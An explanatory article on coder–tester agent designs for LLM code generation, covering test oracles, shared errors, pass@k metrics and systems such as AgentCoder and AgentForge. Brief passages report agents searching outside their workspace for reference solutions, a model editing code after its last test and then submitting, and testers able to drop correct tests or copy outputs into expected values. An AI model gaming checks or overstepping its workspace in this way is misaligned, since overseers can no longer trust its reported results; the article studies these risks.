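# Coder and Tester Agents for Program Synthesis with Language Models: Test Design, PASS/FAIL Feedback and Shared Errors

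## Background: generated code, tests and the problem of knowing the right answer

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of a program from a statement of what it must do. For decades that statement had to be formal, such as a set of logical constraints or a list of example inputs and outputs. Large language models, which learn to continue text by training on very large collections of prose and code, made it possible to use plain English instead. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions that were often a single sentence long and got working Python functions for more than half of them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, presented Codex, an OpenAI model that completed functions from the short description at the top of each one.

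That description, whether in prose or as a list of rules, is the specification. The simplest way to use a model is single-pass generation, in which the model writes the code in one response and neither runs nor revises it. A coder–tester protocol adds a second instance of a model. The coder writes a program, and the tester designs its own tests from the same specification. The tester judges each version of the program, called a candidate, and returns a verdict of PASS or FAIL. The coder revises until it gets a PASS or the budget runs out.

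A function of one line is enough to show why anyone would want the second agent. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, use the leap year as their running example. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 are not leap years, unless they also divide by 400. A coder that keeps only the main rule might write this:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
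    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function is right for 2023 and 2024, and also for 2000, where the two exceptions cancel out. It returns True for 1900, but the correct answer is False. It makes no mistakes between 1901 and 2099, so a user who enters only recent dates will never notice the fault.

Language models do produce code of this sort. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorts the common elements but then converts them to a set, which does not keep order. The output happened to be correct for the few inputs in the original benchmark, but it was wrong when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

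### Tests and oracles

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value, the output its author believes is right. The oracle is whatever determines the right output, such as a trusted program, a known solution or a person. In the leap year example, a person can work out the right output from the calendar rule in seconds. For most real programs, nobody knows the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, and it is much older than language models.

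Researchers who build test collections can often avoid this problem because they have solutions they trust. The pipeline in *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) runs several known solutions to a programming problem on each generated input and keeps the outputs on which they agree. About a quarter of the problems in that dataset accept more than one correct output, such as a set whose elements may come in any order, so they need a special function, rather than a plain comparison, to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

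The tester in a coder–tester protocol has no trusted solution to run, since having one would make the coder unnecessary. *DuET* (2026) divides test writing into choosing a valid input and predicting its output, and describes output prediction as the part that remains difficult. Choosing 1900 to test a leap-year function takes a little experience of where programs break. Predicting that the function should return False requires the tester to apply the specification correctly, which the coder has just attempted too. This is easy for a function that sorts a short list, but for one that simulates a vibrating structure over a thousand time steps, the tester would have to carry out the simulation. *HarnessLLM* (2025) notes that a model that must supply every expected value itself is limited to fairly simple test cases.

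Some checks don't require the tester to know the exact answer. A tester can assert a property that every correct output has, for example that any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. It can also compare two related runs of the program, or compare the program with a second one written for the same task. These checks take little effort and are often useful, but the faulty function above satisfies the divisibility property. Comparing it with a second program would expose the fault only if that program included the century rule. Mughal and Bilal therefore rank such comparisons by independence, with a separately developed program as the strongest evidence of correctness and agreement among several programs from one model as the weakest.

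Their review also distinguishes how a verdict is produced from why it should be believed. Two tests can look identical even though one encodes a written rule and the other only a model's recollection. In just over half of the studies they collected, the verdict was not based on any specification. A tester that works from the specification has a stronger basis for its verdicts, since it can point to the rule behind each expected value. But the model still has to derive the value from the rule, and nothing in the protocol checks that step.

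### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A candidate is either correct or wrong, and it receives either a PASS or a FAIL, which gives four outcomes.

| | Verdict: PASS | Verdict: FAIL |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Wrong program** | Missed fault | Correct rejection |

Both errors can easily occur with leap years. If the tester applies the exception for century years but omits the rule about 400, it writes a test that expects False for 2000, and a correct program gets a FAIL, which is a false alarm. If the tester omits the century rule altogether, it expects True for 1900. The one-line function above also returns True, so it gets a PASS and the fault is missed. This missed fault is caused by a shared error, meaning that the coder and tester have made the same mistake. A fault can also be missed simply because the tester never tries a century year. *Large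 Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, counts the correctness of oracles among the field's central challenges because assertions can agree with faulty code.

Inside the loop, the two cells of each column look the same. The coder cannot tell one kind of PASS from the other, or whether a FAIL came from a bad program or a bad test. Researchers can tell the cases apart using a reference implementation, a trusted program that neither agent sees. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, use theirs to score tests as well as code. They count a generated test as successful only if it accepts the reference and rejects programs with known faults. Both conditions matter, because a test that accepts everything would meet the first and a test that rejects everything would meet the second.

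The table is based on the assumption that everyone agrees on what "correct" means. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Short specifications make such differences more likely. Austin and colleagues found that one of the problems they had collected was to "count the number of squares in a rectangle", which doesn't specify what counts as a square.

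### Counting successes: Pass@1, Pass@3 and Pass³

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers run every task several times. Let n be the number of trials on a task and c the number that succeed. Three common metrics can make the same results look very different. In the table, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero when b is larger than a.

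| Metric | What it estimates | Estimator for one task | Three successes in five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Chance that one attempt is correct | c / n | 3/5 = 60% |
| Pass@3 | Chance that at least one of three attempts is correct | 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3) | 1 − 0/10 = 100% |
| Pass³ | Chance that all three attempts are correct | C(c, 3) / C(n, 3) | 1/10 = 10% |

The reported score is the average over all tasks. The last column is a worked case from Hamdi and colleagues, and a count by hand confirms it. Three of five trials succeed, and there are ten ways to pick three trials out of the five. Every group of three contains at least one success because only two trials failed, which gives 100%. Only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, which gives 10%.

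Treating the observed rate of 60% as the true probability gives biased estimates: 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, for Pass@3, and 0.6³, or 21.6%, for Pass³. Chen and colleagues, whose estimator for "at least one of k" has become standard, showed that this method underestimates Pass@3 on average over many repetitions of the experiment. It also overestimates Pass³ on average. The estimators in the table are unbiased, but with five trials they are still noisy, and an estimate of 100% for Pass@3 does not guarantee a success in the next three runs.

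Pass³, the newer measure, comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, where an agent that succeeds only occasionally is of little use. Two models with the same Pass@1 of 60% can differ widely on Pass@3 and Pass³. If one model always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, its Pass@3 and Pass³ are both 60%. If the other solves every task in three trials out of five, its Pass@3 is 100% and its Pass³ is 10%. Real models fall between these extremes. On the 17 mechanics tasks of Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 in single-pass generation reached 90.6% on Pass@3 and 65.9% on Pass³.

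A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much that choice matters, using a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own tests to choose among the samples, and 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability. That 33-point gap is roughly how much a perfect tester would have improved the model's result. The following year, CodeT tried to close part of the gap by using model-written tests to choose among sampled programs.

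Results from small evaluations need some caution, whatever the metric. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) split the uncertainty of an average score into random variation within each task and differences between tasks. Running more trials per task reduces only the variation within tasks, so five or even fifty trials on each of 17 tasks leave real doubt about how a model would do on another task.

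### HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions

Much of the early evidence on coder–tester systems comes from two benchmarks from 2021. HumanEval has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on much of the public code on GitHub and might have seen solutions to existing exercises. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 tasks. Crowdworkers supplied a description, a solution and three tests for each task, and the solutions average 6.8 lines.

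With so few tests, wrong programs can pass, as the function with the unordered set did. Liu and colleagues therefore built EvalPlus, which uses ChatGPT to generate some difficult inputs, mutates them into many more, and runs a reference solution on each to get the expected output. Their HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per task, compared with 9.6 by their count in the original HumanEval. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% with the added tests. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the matching MBPP+ has 378 tasks with about 104 added tests each.

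While building HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%). Ten of them had wrong logic. One that was meant to validate dates lacked a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999, and no test in the original set exposed the error. According to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the maintainers of MBPP+ removed 21 tasks because of faulty oracles, and the study dropped 28 more where every solution that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones. People wrote and reviewed these answers at leisure, for small problems, and still got a noticeable share wrong, so there is little reason to expect a tester agent to do better by default.

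The two original benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, are nearly saturated for current models. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, report that frontier models now score 95% or more on both benchmarks, and that noise in the datasets accounts for most of the remaining errors. In Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), *One Success Isn't Reliability*, eight recent models score between 90.7% and 95.2% on the stricter HumanEval+. In the same study, giving the models a Python interpreter and asking them to test their solutions before answering changed the scores by between −1.0 and +1.7 points. A model that scores 95% fails only about eight of the 164 tasks, so the benchmark could hardly show the benefit of a better testing method. The models still differ somewhat in how consistently they solve the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 97.0% of them at least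 once in five attempts and 88.4% in all five.

### From self-debugging to a separate tester

The idea of using a separate agent as a tester developed within about a year. In Self-Debugging, from 2023, a model ran its code against tests that the user supplied and revised it based on the results. When there were no tests, it looked for mistakes by explaining its code to itself. Reflexion, from the same year, had the model write a short note on why an attempt had failed and keep it for the next one. CodeCoT removed the need for a user's tests by having one model write both the code and the tests. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that such tests catch syntax errors but can miss functional errors, because the same model wrote the code and the tests. Self-Collaboration used a language model in three roles: analyst, coder and tester. Its tester read the code and predicted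 whether it had bugs, without running it. Later systems, including AgentCoder, added a dedicated test designer. In AgentCoder, this agent writes tests without seeing the program, and a script runs them.

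## The loop step by step, and what each agent may see

AgentCoder is one arrangement of a loop that later systems keep in outline and change in the details. In general form, the loop looks like this:

```text
give the specification to the coder and the tester
candidate = coder writes a program
tests     = tester writes inputs and expected values

repeat until the budget runs out:
    results = run the tests on the candidate
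    verdict = PASS or FAIL, judged from the results
    if the verdict is PASS:
        return the candidate
    feedback  = report on what failed
    candidate = coder revises the program using the feedback

return the latest candidate, or report a failure
```

Suppose the coder submits the one-line leap-year function and the tester has a correct test for 1900. The verdict is FAIL. The coder gets a report, adds the century rule and submits again.

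The contents of that report affect how the coder fixes the function. If the coder receives the whole test file, it can get a PASS by adding a line that returns False only for 1900, which leaves 1800 wrong. If it receives only the word FAIL, it has to guess which part of the rule it missed. A tester that reads the function before writing its tests may base them on the function's leap-year rule, whereas a tester with only the specification has to find the century rule there.

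Designs differ considerably in what each agent may see. They also differ in what happens when the rounds run out. AgentCoder returns whatever version it has, while Hamdi and colleagues count a run without an approved program as a failure.

### AgentCoder: tests written without sight of the program

AgentCoder has three agents, two of which call a language model. The programmer follows a prompt with four steps: clarify the task, choose an algorithm, write pseudocode, and turn it into Python. The test designer gets the same task description but not the program, and is prompted to write basic tests, edge cases and large inputs. The executor is an ordinary Python script that runs the program against the tests and, if any fail, sends the error messages to the programmer. The loop stops when every test passes or after five rounds.

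A script produces the verdict mechanically and with little compute. One failed assertion means FAIL, even if the assertion itself is wrong. Using a script also reduces the number of agents needed. With GPT-4 on HumanEval, Huang and colleagues report an overhead of 56,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for their system, compared with 138,200 for MetaGPT and 183,700 for ChatDev, which imitate software companies with five and seven agents respectively.

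The paper's example is a HumanEval task that asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The programmer writes a double loop over all pairs. The test designer writes eight tests, including an empty list, a list of identical numbers and a list of 100,000 evenly spaced values.

The illustration contains a mistake that Huang and colleagues do not mention. "Closer than" excludes equality, and HumanEval's own solution uses a strict comparison, but the programmer's function returns True when the gap exactly equals the threshold. Two of the eight tests contain the same error. One requires True for the list 1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0 with a threshold of 1.0, where the closest pair is exactly 1.0 apart. The other requires True for three equal numbers and a threshold of zero. A correct program would fail both tests, and this incorrect one would pass them. The test designer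 never saw the function, so hiding the code was not enough to prevent a shared error.

Huang and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system with GPT-3.5 to find out what each part contributes. HumanEval-ET is a version of HumanEval with more tests per task.

| Configuration | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 61.0% | 52.4% |
| Programmer and test designer, with no execution | 64.0% | 54.3% |
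| Programmer and executor, with only the tests in the task description | 64.6% | 55.5% |
| One agent that writes the code and then the tests | 71.3% | 61.6% |
| Full AgentCoder | 79.9% | 77.4% |

In the second configuration, the programmer read the generated tests and decided, without running them, whether the code needed changes, which added 3 points on HumanEval. Running the two or three examples that come with each task added 3.6 points. Generating more tests and running them added 18.9. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on both having enough tests and running them.

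Most of the improvement came in the first round. The programmer alone solved 100 of the 164 tasks. With the full loop, the count rose to 122 (74.4%) after one round, then to 124, 125, 129 and 131 (79.9%) over the next four.

The last two rows of the table give the most relevant comparison for a separate tester. A single agent that wrote both the code and the tests solved 117 HumanEval tasks, 14 fewer than the full system. On the stricter HumanEval-ET, the difference was 26 tasks. The single agent achieved somewhat more than half of the full system's improvement over the programmer alone on HumanEval, but only about a third of it on HumanEval-ET. Many of the programs it accepted had faults that the original benchmark's tests missed.

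Huang and colleagues also checked the generated tests by running each one on the benchmark's known solution, and counted a test as accurate if the solution passed. Accuracy on HumanEval was 87.8% with a separate test designer and 61.0% with the single agent. HumanEval has 164 tasks, and all the accuracy figures they give for it are multiples of 1/164, which suggests that they counted tasks rather than individual tests, and that one bad test made a task's whole set inaccurate. If so, the separate designer wrote at least one test that would reject a correct program for 20 of the tasks, and no correct program could get a PASS on those tasks, however many rounds the loop ran.

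Accuracy in this sense measures false alarms, not missed faults. Line coverage, the share of the known solution's lines that the tests execute, partly makes up for this. It was 87.5% with the separate test designer and 72.5% with the single agent. But coverage does not measure whether the tests would reject a wrong program, since a test can execute a line without checking a case where that line gives a wrong result.

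### What the AgentCoder results leave open

Huang and colleagues credit the accuracy of their tests to the prompt they wrote for the test designer when they compare AgentCoder with plain GPT-3.5 and earlier systems, but to the separation of roles when they compare it with the single agent. Their appendix prints the prompts for the separate agents but not for the single one, so a reader can't tell how far the two requests for tests differed. The single agent also had more work to do in its conversation, which already contained its own program. A cleaner experiment would keep the test designer's prompt word for word and change only whether the program appears above it.

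The comparisons with other systems are weaker than these ablations because Huang and colleagues took the baseline scores from other papers. Their table lists GPT-4 without any agents at 67.6% on HumanEval and AgentCoder with GPT-4 at 96.3%, an improvement of almost 29 points. Liu and colleagues measured GPT-4 alone at 88.4%, which would reduce the improvement to about 8 points. Different GPT-4 versions and prompts could explain much of the difference between the two baselines, and copying scores from other papers doesn't control for either.

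*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reran several published coding agents five times each on all 164 HumanEval tasks and found that the original evaluations had used different subsets of the benchmark. One evaluation dropped three tasks because they had no example tests. Another marked programs as correct when they had passed only some of a task's tests, which alone changed the accuracy by 3%. The study attributes many of the discrepancies to poor standardisation of the benchmark rather than to mistakes by the developers.

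In AgentCoder's MBPP experiments, the coder seems to have received error messages from the same tests that determined its score. The executor script in the paper's appendix has one function that reports the score and another that tests the code for feedback. Both use the tests from a field called `test_list`, the name under which MBPP stores its own tests. *CODESIM* (2025), which presents a competing multi-agent system, also objects that AgentCoder used all of MBPP's test cases as public ones. Such feedback gives the coder an advantage that no real user could provide, so the jump on MBPP from 47.9% for the programmer alone to 89.9% for the full system is poor evidence for the value of a separate test designer.

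*CODESIM* also reports failing to reproduce AgentCoder's HumanEval scores. With ChatGPT, AgentCoder reached 56.7% after four rounds, compared with the published 79.9%. With GPT-4, it reached 17.7% after two rounds, compared with 96.3%. The two attempts cost about $500. The 17.7% score is far below what GPT-4 achieves without agents, so something in the software or its setup must have broken. The attempts cast doubt on the published figures but don't show what the right ones would be. AgentCoder is more useful today as a clear reference design than as a measurement of how much a second agent helps.

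### The finite element protocol: a tester that can run the program but not read it

Hamdi and colleagues cite AgentCoder as a similar design but give their tester much more to do. Their tasks come from finite element analysis, which computes how a structure responds to loads by dividing it into small pieces and solving the equations for all the pieces together. Each task has a long specification that gives the function's name and arguments, the physical problem, the numerical method, the shape and order of the arrays, and the conditions under which the function should raise an error. Both agents receive the specification, and each keeps its own conversation history.

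The protocol extends a single-agent system called SimpleAgent, in which one model writes, runs and submits its code. SimpleAgent accepts a submission only if the agent has run some Python and the latest run ended without an error, so the agent can still test one version and submit another. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed submissions from SimpleAgent and a second system, and found 15 in which the model changed the code after its last test, 14 of them from SimpleAgent. The protocol prevents this by assigning submission to a separate tester, which runs its suite on the version it is about to submit.

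AgentCoder's script, as printed, has a similar gap. In each round it runs the tests and then generates a new version, so it never tests the version from the fifth and last round.

In the coder–tester protocol, the coder may run its own code at most three times before it publishes a candidate. The system rejects further requests to run code until the coder publishes. Hamdi and colleagues chose this limit to encourage regular exchange with the tester. Without it, a coder could use most of the budget on private checks and consult the tester only once, at the end.

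The tester receives the candidate as a function it can call and as a compiled `.pyc` file, but without the Python source. It writes tests from the specification and can also call the function on inputs of its choice. Its access falls between that of AgentCoder's test designer, which sees none of the program, and that of a code reviewer, which sees all of it. Being able to try inputs makes it easier to track down a fault, but the tester could also copy the function's output into a test as the expected value, a risk that AgentCoder's test designer does not face.

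Compiling is a modest barrier, because a `.pyc` file holds the program's instructions for the Python interpreter and many of its names and constants, and Python's standard library includes a disassembler that prints them in readable form. Hamdi and colleagues do not report whether either tester tried disassembling the files. In preliminary runs of another setup, they did see agents search outside their workspace for the reference solutions.

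The tester keeps its suite from one candidate to the next and reruns it each time, so if a fix for one fault brings back another that the tests cover, the rerun catches it. In one run, the suite grew from 15 tests to 27 over three candidates. The tester may also rewrite or delete earlier tests. This lets it correct a wrong expected value, which AgentCoder's script cannot do, but it also lets it drop a correct test because the coder's program keeps failing it.

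After a failed run, the tester sends the coder a message that can describe the discrepancy, suggest a cause and propose a correction. The system adds the names of the failing tests. The coder does not receive the test files or the full logs, but how much this hides depends on what the tester writes. If the tester writes that the function should return False for 1900, the coder learns the whole test. A test named `test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year` reveals just as much.

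*Building to the Test* (2026) uses a stricter version of the same rule. Its coding agents receive a working table component written in React, a library for building web pages, and must recreate its behaviour in Angular, a competing framework. The oracle is a fixed set of 222 tests. For each test, the agent sees the name and a pass or fail result, with no written explanation. The paper argues that the name identifies the behaviour to fix without revealing how the test checks it. This works well when people have prepared the tests in advance and know they are sound. If a language model has just invented the tests, a coder that sees only a test's name and result cannot notice that the expected value is wrong.

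Only the tester can submit the final program, and only when its suite contains at least one test and every test passes. Passing the tests is a weaker safeguard than the tester's approval, because the tester controls which tests are in the suite. But the requirement does prevent the tester from approving a program based solely on its own reading of the code.

The two agents share a budget of two million tokens and two hours per task. Each may take up to 200 steps, and the coder may publish up to 50 candidates. Hamdi and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in both roles, and Astra as coder with Fable as tester scored highest, with 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass³. None of the 170 runs hit a limit. Hamdi and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, and it differed from SimpleAgent in many ways at once, including a second model from another developer, the retained suite,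 the written feedback and the submission rule.

### A fixed test for repairing existing code

In *ExecCritic* (2026), by contrast, neither agent can change a test after it is submitted. The system deals with reported issues in existing repositories rather than with new functions. A test agent reads the issue and the unrepaired code and writes a focused regression test, which fails while the bug is present. It submits the test with the exact command for running it and a structured description of the behaviour it checks. A repair agent then revises the source code using the test's output and decides when to stop and submit.

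In repair work, unlike in the other two protocols, the system can check a new test before the repair agent starts by running it on the unrepaired code and requiring a clean failure. A test that passes on that code cannot be detecting the bug. When a coder writes a function from scratch, there is no earlier faulty version to run the test on. Even in repair work, the check doesn't establish that the test will pass on correct code. A test with a wrong expected value also fails on the unrepaired code, and it keeps failing after a correct repair.

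The test cannot change once repair begins, so the repair agent cannot weaken it to make a patch pass, but neither agent can correct a bad test either. Because the repair agent makes the final decision, it could in principle submit a patch that fails the test.

### AgentForge: a tester that receives the code

AgentForge, which Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForge*, designed for issues in real repositories, gives the tester the program from the start. It divides the work among five roles, all played by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with different prompts:

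- The planner turns the issue into a list of steps.
- The coder carries out a step by writing a new file or a small change to an existing one.
- The tester receives the resulting code and the planner's description of the step, and writes tests for typical use, edge cases and errors.
- The debugger receives the code and the full error output after a failed run, and may try up to three repairs.
- The critic receives the original task and all the results, and answers PASS or FAIL.

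The tester gets the code and about one sentence from the plan, but not the issue as the user wrote it. If the planner misunderstands the issue, the coder and tester both inherit the misunderstanding, and the tester also sees the coder's interpretation. The debugger has even less information, because the paper's formulas give it the code and the error output but no statement of the task. When a test is wrong, the debugger has nothing to check it against, and the natural response is to change the code until the error disappears.

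Kumar and colleagues' algorithm ends the debugging loop after three unsuccessful repairs and moves on to the next step, even though they describe execution as a gate that every change must get through. The critic alone then decides whether the system returns the code, and the algorithm allows it to answer PASS even after a failed run. After a PASS, the system also stores the task and its code in a memory that the planner consults on later tasks, so a missed fault can become an example for future work.

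The system resolved 40.0% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues and the tests that confirm their fixes. On the first 100 issues, the full system resolved 42. Without the critic it resolved 38, without the debugger 31, without the tester 28 and without the planner 19. Removing the tester also removes the failing tests that the debugger needs, so the loss of 14 issues reflects the whole cycle of testing and repair. The ablation supports having tests and running them, but it doesn't show whether the tester should see the program, because no configuration gave the tester the issue without the code.

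The error analysis suggests a possible drawback of showing it. Kumar and colleagues examined 30 failed tasks and classed eight as ineffective patches. In some of these eight, the tests depended on details, such as function names, that the patch itself had changed. They report this share as 34%, but no whole number of cases out of eight gives that percentage, so the observation is more useful than the figure.

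In a repository, it is useful to give the tester the code because a test has to import the right module and call functions by their actual names, and an issue report often mentions neither. The finite element tasks avoid this problem because each specification fixes the function's name and arguments. *ExecCritic* solves it by letting the test agent read the code as it was before the repair, which supplies the names without exposing the new patch.

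| Design | Source of the task for the tester | What the tester sees of the new code | What the coder or repairer gets after a failure | Who accepts the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoder (Huang and colleagues) | The specification, same as the programmer | Nothing | Error messages | A script, when every test passes |
| Finite element protocol (Hamdi and colleagues) | The specification, same as the coder | A compiled version it can run, without source | Written feedback and the names of failing tests, without test files or full logs | The tester, if its suite is not empty and every test passes |
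| *ExecCritic* | The issue report and the unrepaired code | Nothing; the test is fixed before repair begins | The output of the fixed test | The repair agent |
| AgentForge (Kumar and colleagues) | The planner's description of one step | The full source | The full error output, which goes to a separate debugger | The critic, a language model that reads the task and all results |

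## Designing tests from the specification

A tester that cannot see the program has to write its tests from the specification. One way is to break the specification into rules, each narrow enough for a single test to check. For each rule, the tester picks an input that a program would get wrong if it ignored the rule, and works out the expected value from the rule. It should never take the expected value from the candidate program, because a tester that sees faulty code tends to treat the fault as intended. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests written by models given only a deliberately vague task description caught more faults than those written by models that were also given the code.

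### A worked example: parsing a range of integers

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, use the example of a function that expands a range of integers. The coder gets a ticket, a short request like those programmers receive at work: "a-b" should give the list from a to b with both ends included, and a bare "n" should give [n]. Claude Opus 4.8 responded with a program that works like this:

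```python
def parse_range(text):
    first, dash, last = text.strip().partition("-")
    if not dash:
        return [int(first)]
    low, high = int(first), int(last)
    if low > high:
        raise ValueError("range runs backwards")
    return list(range(low, high + 1))
```

The program handles "2-5" and "7" correctly, and it rejects "5-1" with a clear message, even though the ticket doesn't mention ranges that run backwards. Haeri and Ghelichi point out three inputs it handles badly. It splits "1-2-3" at the first hyphen and then fails to convert "2-3" to an integer. It fails in the same way on an empty string, and on "-3-5", where nothing comes before the first hyphen. In each case the user gets Python's integer conversion error instead of a message that the range is malformed.

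The full specification has five rules. The table gives one possible test for each, with the results for the Opus program and for a simpler draft from the same study. The simpler draft splits the text at every hyphen and uses the first two pieces without checking which is larger.

| Rule | Input | Expected value | Opus program | Simpler draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a-b" gives an ascending list with both ends | "2-5" | [2, 3, 4, 5] | Correct | Correct |
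| A bare "n" gives [n] | "7" | [7] | Correct | Correct |
| An error if a is greater than b | "5-1" | Error | Clear error | [] |
| An error for malformed text | "1-2-3" | Error | Unclear error | [1, 2] |
| An error for empty text | "" | Error | Unclear error | Unclear error |

The test format in the study records whether a call should raise an error, but not which error or what message. By that standard, the Opus program satisfies all five rules, and only the simpler draft has faults that the tests could catch. If the message matters to users, someone has to add it to the rules. The rules also don't specify whether bounds can be negative, so "-3-5" could be malformed text or the range from −3 to 5. A tester that includes this input has to guess the expected result.

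Even when a rule is clear, the tester can choose an input that doesn't expose the fault. Another function in the study divides a list into chunks and must raise an error for any chunk size below 1. The tester tried a size of 0. The faulty programs raised an error for 0, so they passed, even though they accepted −1.

### An experiment that changed one line of the prompt

Haeri and Ghelichi tested whether model-written tests help because of their number or because of what the tester knows. They wrote 18 small Python tasks with tickets that left out part of the required behaviour. In one condition, the tester got the ticket and the list of rules, and wrote one test per rule. In the other, it got only the ticket and was told to include invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. The two prompts differed in a single line. The tester was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both conditions, and it wrote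 the same number of tests for each task, between three and five. A model then repaired the program using the failing tests. Haeri and Ghelichi checked whether the final program was correct with a hand-written test suite that no model saw and that covered more than the listed rules.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the small and medium models of Anthropic's Claude family, each wrote three programs per task for eight of the tasks. Of these 48 programs, 30 were faulty. The table shows the results after one round of repair.

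| What the tester gets | Faulty programs caught | Programs correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tester | – | 38% |
| The ticket | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| The ticket and a request for edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| The ticket and the list of rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Haeri and Ghelichi then added the larger Opus 4.8 as a third coder. This time they allowed two rounds of repair with the tester that was asked for edge cases, but still only one with the tester that was given the rules. For each of the three coders, 62% of the programs ended up correct without the rules and 100% with them. They also ran 12 tasks with one model from another company in every role. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, the rules raised the number of correct programs from 26 to all 36, a gain of 28 percentage points. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, they raised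 it from 26 to 33, a gain of 19 points. The rules helped on nine of the 18 tasks and made no difference on the other nine.

Some of the gain came from better repairs. On six of the tasks, both testers caught 40 of 42 faulty programs, but 96% of the programs ended up correct when the tester had the rules and 78% when it did not. Most of that difference came from a function that writes durations as text and should omit any unit whose value is zero. The tester without this rule required "1h 0m 0s" where the right answer was "1h", and the repair step then changed programs to produce the wrong text.

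The rules also reduced false alarms. On three further functions, tests written without the rules rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written from the rules. The 33% is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the wrong expected values were for one input, 0, to a function that converts a positive integer to the letters of a spreadsheet column. Every suite written without the rules required an error for 0, where the trusted program returns an empty string. Many programmers would also expect an error. A better test used eight functions from Python's standard library, which Haeri and Ghelichi did not write, as the oracle. Without the rules, the tester guessed wrongly at details such as how the library treats extra spaces when it shortens text, and its tests rejected correct programs in 68% of checks, compared with 0% with the rules.

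A further experiment makes the size of the effect less certain. When Haeri and Ghelichi reran the testers on the same 30 faulty programs through a different service, Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 without the rules, compared with 18 in the main experiment. They do not explain the discrepancy. Weaker testers still made mistakes when given the rules. GPT-4o-mini's tests rejected 67% of the correct programs, and GPT-5-mini's rejected 44%. Older models often got expected values wrong even for simple functions. *DeCon* (2025) found that 62.4% of the assertions four models wrote for HumanEval were incorrect.

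### More tests or better-informed tests

The extra line in the prompt adds the content of the specification, divides it into rules and asks for a test of each. Haeri and Ghelichi separated the effects of these changes using the same 30 faulty programs. A tester that planned which behaviours to check, without seeing the specification, caught 2. Its prompt did not ask for invalid inputs, so this result should be compared with the 0 caught with the plain ticket, not the 18 caught with the prompt that did ask for them. A tester that got the specification as a paragraph caught 27, and one that got it as a checklist caught all 30. The three programs missed with the paragraph were all versions of a function that divides a sum of money. The tester had the relevant rule but did not write a test that triggered the fault.

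Most of the benefit came from a few of the rules. With only one rule per task, the tester caught 70% of the faulty programs when the rule described invalid input and none when it described ordinary use.

The number of tests mattered much less. Doubling the tests from the plain ticket raised detection only from 0 to 3 of 30, but the prompt for those tests didn't ask for edge cases, so this is weak evidence about doubling a better suite. Another experiment used six functions whose edge cases come from published standards and common conventions, such as the format of internet addresses. When the tester was asked for edge cases but not given the rules, one suite caught 9 of 29 faulty programs, two together caught 15, and eight together still caught 15. A single suite written from the rules caught all 29. Without the rules, the tester kept trying the same obvious cases and missed others, such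 as an address with a leading zero in one of its numbers.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, give a formula for this kind of plateau. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a given faulty program. Let ρ be the average correlation between tests, which is 0 if they catch the fault independently and 1 if they always catch or miss it together. Then n tests are worth about this many independent ones:

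n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The chance that a suite of n tests catches the fault is at most about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff, where p is each test's chance of exposing the fault and n_eff is the number of independent tests the suite is worth. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between tests, so the chance levels off below 100%. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing the fault, twenty independent tests would catch it 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the twenty are worth about 3.5 independent tests and catch it 54% of the time, and adding more tests would not raise this above 59%.

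The formula treats p and ρ as fixed, so it applies to adding more tests of the same sort. A test based on a new rule can change both. Ma and colleagues found a similar plateau when they tested programs for competition problems on random inputs, even though they took every expected value from a known solution.

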